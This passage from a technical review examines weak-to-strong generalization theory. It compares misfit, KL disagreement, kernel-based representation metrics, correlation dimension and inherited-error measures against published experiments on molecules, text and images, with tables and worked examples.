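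In simulations with 100 tasks, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. But when Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, making the one with the better representation the teacher, the student became worse by about the same amount. Misfit alone therefore can't be used to distinguish a gain from a loss. The larger network also doesn't always have the better representation. With little pretraining data, an eight-layer student did worse than its two-layer teacher.

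An identity that Li and Cai prove explains both results. For linear regression on a fixed representation with unlimited data, it amounts to

gain = misfit − 2 × average(u · v),

where u is the part of the truth that the student cannot express and v is the part of the teacher's label that the student does not absorb. If the student can express the whole truth, u is zero and the gain equals the misfit. If the teacher is perfect, u and v are the same, and the gain is minus the misfit. Estimating the correction takes true labels.

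### Misfit on real molecules

Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on three datasets of molecular properties. The student was a linear layer on MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules, and the teachers were eight two-layer networks with hidden sizes from 8 to 96. In their plots, the gain rises with the misfit. They also suggest choosing the teacher with the smallest difference between its true error and the misfit.

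The rank correlations below are calculated from their published averages. A value of 1 means that a ranking orders the students exactly by true error.

| Dataset | Teacher's error minus misfit | Student's true error | Rank correlation for the rule | Rank correlation for teacher size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL | −0.89 to 0.49 | 1.39 to 3.44 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 to 6.76 | 3.84 to 10.45 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
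| Lipop | 0.90 to 1.20 | 1.07 to 1.24 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

In all 24 cases, the student's true error is above the supposed upper bound, so the gain is smaller than the misfit. Some of the bounds are negative, which a squared error cannot be. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that their basic theorem omits terms that are not negligible here. These terms account for limited data and for cases where the true function lies outside the set the student can represent.

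The rule is also less impressive than it first appears. Ranking the students by teacher size needs no labels and works better than the rule on two of the three datasets. The rule needs true labels to measure the teacher's error, and anyone with those labels can measure each student's error directly.

On Lipop, the misfit exceeds the gain by about 0.04 for the smallest teacher and 0.17 for the largest. A possible reason, based on the identity, is that a better teacher captures more of the truth that the student cannot express, and the misfit includes this part as if it were teacher error that the student had corrected.

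### Disagreement in classification

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Misfit becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. Its value depends on which set comes first, and the guarantee needs the student's probabilities first, whereas ordinary training puts the teacher's first.

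Linear classifiers also violate the convexity condition, because the average of two logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted mixture of k classifiers on the student's representation. The gain in cross-entropy is then at least the misfit minus an error that scales as √(c/k), where c is the number of classes, not expansion. They mostly used k = 100.

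In the text experiments, the smallest GPT-2 model taught three larger ones on four datasets. As the student got larger, its misfit rose and its test loss fell. The same happened with images, where AlexNet taught two stronger networks. However, each trend is based on only three students per text dataset and two per image dataset. A larger student could also have both a higher misfit and a lower loss for other reasons.

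The misfit was again consistently larger than the gain. The two matched more closely when Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured both models' losses against the predictions of the best strong model trained on true labels, rather than against the true labels. The student can express those predictions, so the failure of realizability probably explains much of the gap between misfit and gain.

The guarantee concerns loss and does not extend to accuracy. With two classes, disagreement consists of corrected labels and spoiled ones, so

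gain in accuracy = disagreement − 2 × share of labels spoiled,

which makes disagreement an upper limit on the gain in accuracy, not a lower one. The film-review experiment shows how misleading it can be. According to the counts derived earlier, the students disagree with the rule on 24 of 200 covered negative reviews and gain 14 correct labels. On the positive reviews they disagree on 58 of 200 and lose 4. Disagreement ranks the two classes in the wrong order, while measured expansion (0.85 and 0.50) ranks them correctly. This is only one pair of classes, and the expansion measurement had the advantage of true labels.

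Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a similar limit for KL loss with the teacher's probabilities as the first argument. The student's true loss can differ from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. A student that imitates its teacher almost perfectly can therefore improve on it only slightly, but a student that disagrees with it a lot may still have a large loss.

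### A metric from two representations

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, estimate what the teacher cannot learn but the student can. They start with n unlabelled inputs and compute a kernel matrix K for each model, whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the model's representations of inputs i and j. They keep only the directions in which the representations vary most. For each model they then compute

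P = (K/n) · (K/n + βI)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and β stands for the strength of regularization. P keeps the patterns of labels that the model can easily produce and shrinks the others. For example, with β = 0.1, P multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue 0.9 by 0.9, and one with eigenvalue 0.01 by only 0.09.

If P_w belongs to the teacher and P_s to the student, I − P_w picks out the patterns that the teacher misses, and P_s keeps those that the student can produce. The main theorem concerns the mean squared difference between two versions of the student, one trained on weak labels and one on true labels. In the limit of large samples, this difference is

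‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n,

where y is the list of true labels. To remove y, Xue and colleagues use the operator norm ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any list of labels. The metric therefore describes the worst possible task for a pair of models, which may be quite unlike the actual one.

One of their examples shows how the student removes part of the teacher's error. The true label y is a random number with variance 1. The student's representation contains y itself, while the teacher's contains a mixture of y and independent noise, in which y accounts for 60% of the variance. The teacher's predictions underestimate y, which contributes 0.16 to its error, and include some of the noise, which contributes 0.24. The student inherits only the 0.16, because the noise is not among the main directions of its representation.

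The misfit theorem holds exactly in this example, since the misfit on new inputs and the gain are both 0.24. On the training inputs, however, the student reproduces the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, using many small random features that have no effect on new inputs. A tester who measured misfit on the training inputs would find almost none and predict no gain.

Xue and colleagues object that Lang and colleagues' theory doesn't cover cases like this because it attributes corrections to a student's failure to fit the weak labels. The objection is weaker if the weak error is measured on new inputs, as in the film-review experiment, because a student that memorises its training labels can still disagree with the teacher on new reviews.

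### How well the metric predicts results

Xue and colleagues kept the student fixed in each experiment and varied the teacher.

| Student | Teachers | Tasks | What training changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small networks | Three molecular properties | A linear layer |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | Two sets of moral judgements | A linear layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | All weights |

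Xue and colleagues report strong rank correlations between the metric and the student's error on all eight datasets. The Qwen result is the most relevant to current practice because the student in that experiment had no fixed representations, although the theory assumes them. The researchers used the pretrained model's internal activations in their place. Among the smaller teachers, the metric also predicted the student's error much better than the size of the teacher's activations did.

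For Qwen, they tried up to 98 combinations of settings per dataset and reported the best. Choosing the best combination requires knowing the students' true errors, so this test needed true labels even though the formula does not. The worst combination still gave a correlation of about 0.6 on each dataset. With 28 teachers, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

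The metric predicts the student's error rather than its gain, and a lower error can come with a smaller gain. In the example with noise, let η be the share of the teacher's signal that comes from y. The teacher's error is 1 − η, the student's is (1 − η)², and the gain is η(1 − η). Raising η from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the student's error from 0.16 to 0.01 and the gain from 0.24 to 0.09. A metric that correctly ranked these teachers by the student's error would therefore rank them in reverse order of gain. The published correlations may arise partly because better teachers produce better students. Comparing the metric with the teacher's own accuracy would help to settle this, but the baselines in the experiments are measures of model size and dimension.

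A related measure can lead to the opposite choice of teacher. *Discrepancies Are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses linear regression in which both models' useful features occupy few dimensions. Its "correlation dimension" measures how much the two sets of features overlap. In an experiment on estimating people's ages from photographs, Dong and colleagues found that when the features overlapped less, the student tended to recover a larger share of the performance gap between its teacher and a student trained on true labels.

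A teacher with very different features from the student's looks promising by that measure but poor by the kernel metric, because such a teacher misses much of what the student can learn. The measures concern different sources of error. Dong and colleagues assume that both models can express the truth well, so the teacher's errors come mainly from noise in its training data, and the student filters out the noise in teacher features that it does not share. The kernel metric deals with teachers that lack features the task requires. A tester would need to know which problem is more serious before choosing a measure.

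### Choosing a teacher by the errors a student inherits

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai study how to choose or combine several teachers for one student. For linear regression on a fixed representation, they split a teacher's squared error into a part the student can express, and so inherits, and a part it filters out. The student's error is the inherited part plus a floor, which is the error it would have even with true labels. So the gain is the filtered part minus the floor.

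Two equally accurate teachers can thus produce students with very different errors. In one of their examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in both situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures fit a floor of 2 on the student's error and a teacher's error made of two parts, 4 and 1. The student's error is 2 + 1 = 3 if it filters out the larger part, but 2 + 4 = 6, worse than the teacher's, if it filters out the smaller one.

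Li and Cai tested this on simulated teachers. When the teachers' errors were spread evenly over all directions, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70. When the errors had more structure, it fell to 0.34. They constructed the teachers themselves and leave open how often such a mismatch occurs in practice, so the experiment illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

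A modest number of true labels can determine the sign of the gain, which unlabelled data cannot do in general, as their example in the previous section showed. In another simulation, they counted the labels needed to get the sign right for every teacher at once with 90% probability. If all the gains depended on the same unknown quantity, 100 to 110 labels were enough, whether there were 2 teachers or 256. If the gains depended on independent quantities, the number rose from 175 labels for 2 teachers to 749 for 256. These counts depend on the noise and on how far the gains are from zero, but they suggest that a small labelled sample can replace many assumptions.

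### How these measures compare with expansion

| Quantity | Computed from | True labels | Match with observed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion, c | Student's answers to inputs and generated neighbours | Necessary | Higher in the film-review class where students clearly improved |
| Overlap density | Teacher's confidence and student's activations | Not necessary | Accuracy generally rose with it, but label quality may be the reason |
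| Misfit, squared loss | Both models' predictions on fresh inputs | Only to turn it into an error bound | Equal to the gain in simulations, larger than the gain on molecules |
| Misfit, KL divergence | Both models' predicted probabilities | Only to turn it into a loss bound | Rose as test loss fell, with two or three students per dataset |
| Kernel metric | Both models' representations | Not in the formula, but used to tune it for Qwen | Strong correlation with the student's error, not its gain |
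| Correlation dimension | Both models' features | Not necessary | Smaller overlap went with a larger recovered share on age estimation |
| Inherited error | Teacher's errors and student's learning rule | Necessary | Simulations only |

None of the papers that propose these rival measures reports expansion for the same models, so there is no direct comparison between the measures and expansion. Xue and colleagues contrast their theory with Lang and colleagues' theory only in words.

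The rival measures are much easier to compute for large models. A kernel metric for Qwen-7B needs only unlabelled inputs and some matrix algebra. But these measures rely on assumptions that often fail. In the film-review experiment, the same kind of student trained on true labels is still wrong on 10.6% of reviews, so it does not satisfy the realizability condition behind misfit. Expansion does not require a convex class or a student that can represent the true labelling exactly, but it does require suitable neighbours and a student that treats them alike.

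A correlation across pairs of models can help someone choose among 28 teachers, but it doesn't show whether the resulting student is wrong on 5% of inputs or 30%. The kernel metric also gives an upper bound on the difference between the student trained on weak labels and the one trained on true labels. In the example with noise, that bound is 0.40, the same as the teacher's error, although the actual difference is 0.16. A second version, ‖P_s(I − P_w)P_s‖, gives exactly 0.16, but its bound is tight only if the student would be nearly perfect with true labels.

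A direct comparison would take little effort on the film reviews. A tester could replace "incredible" and "horrible" with, say, 30 other pairs of keywords, train the same SentenceBERT student on each rule's labels, and measure c, the disagreement and the gain for each pair. The keyword counts could serve as the teacher's representation for the kernel metric. Including each rule's accuracy as a baseline would show whether c, the disagreement or the kernel metric predicts the gain better than the teacher's accuracy does.
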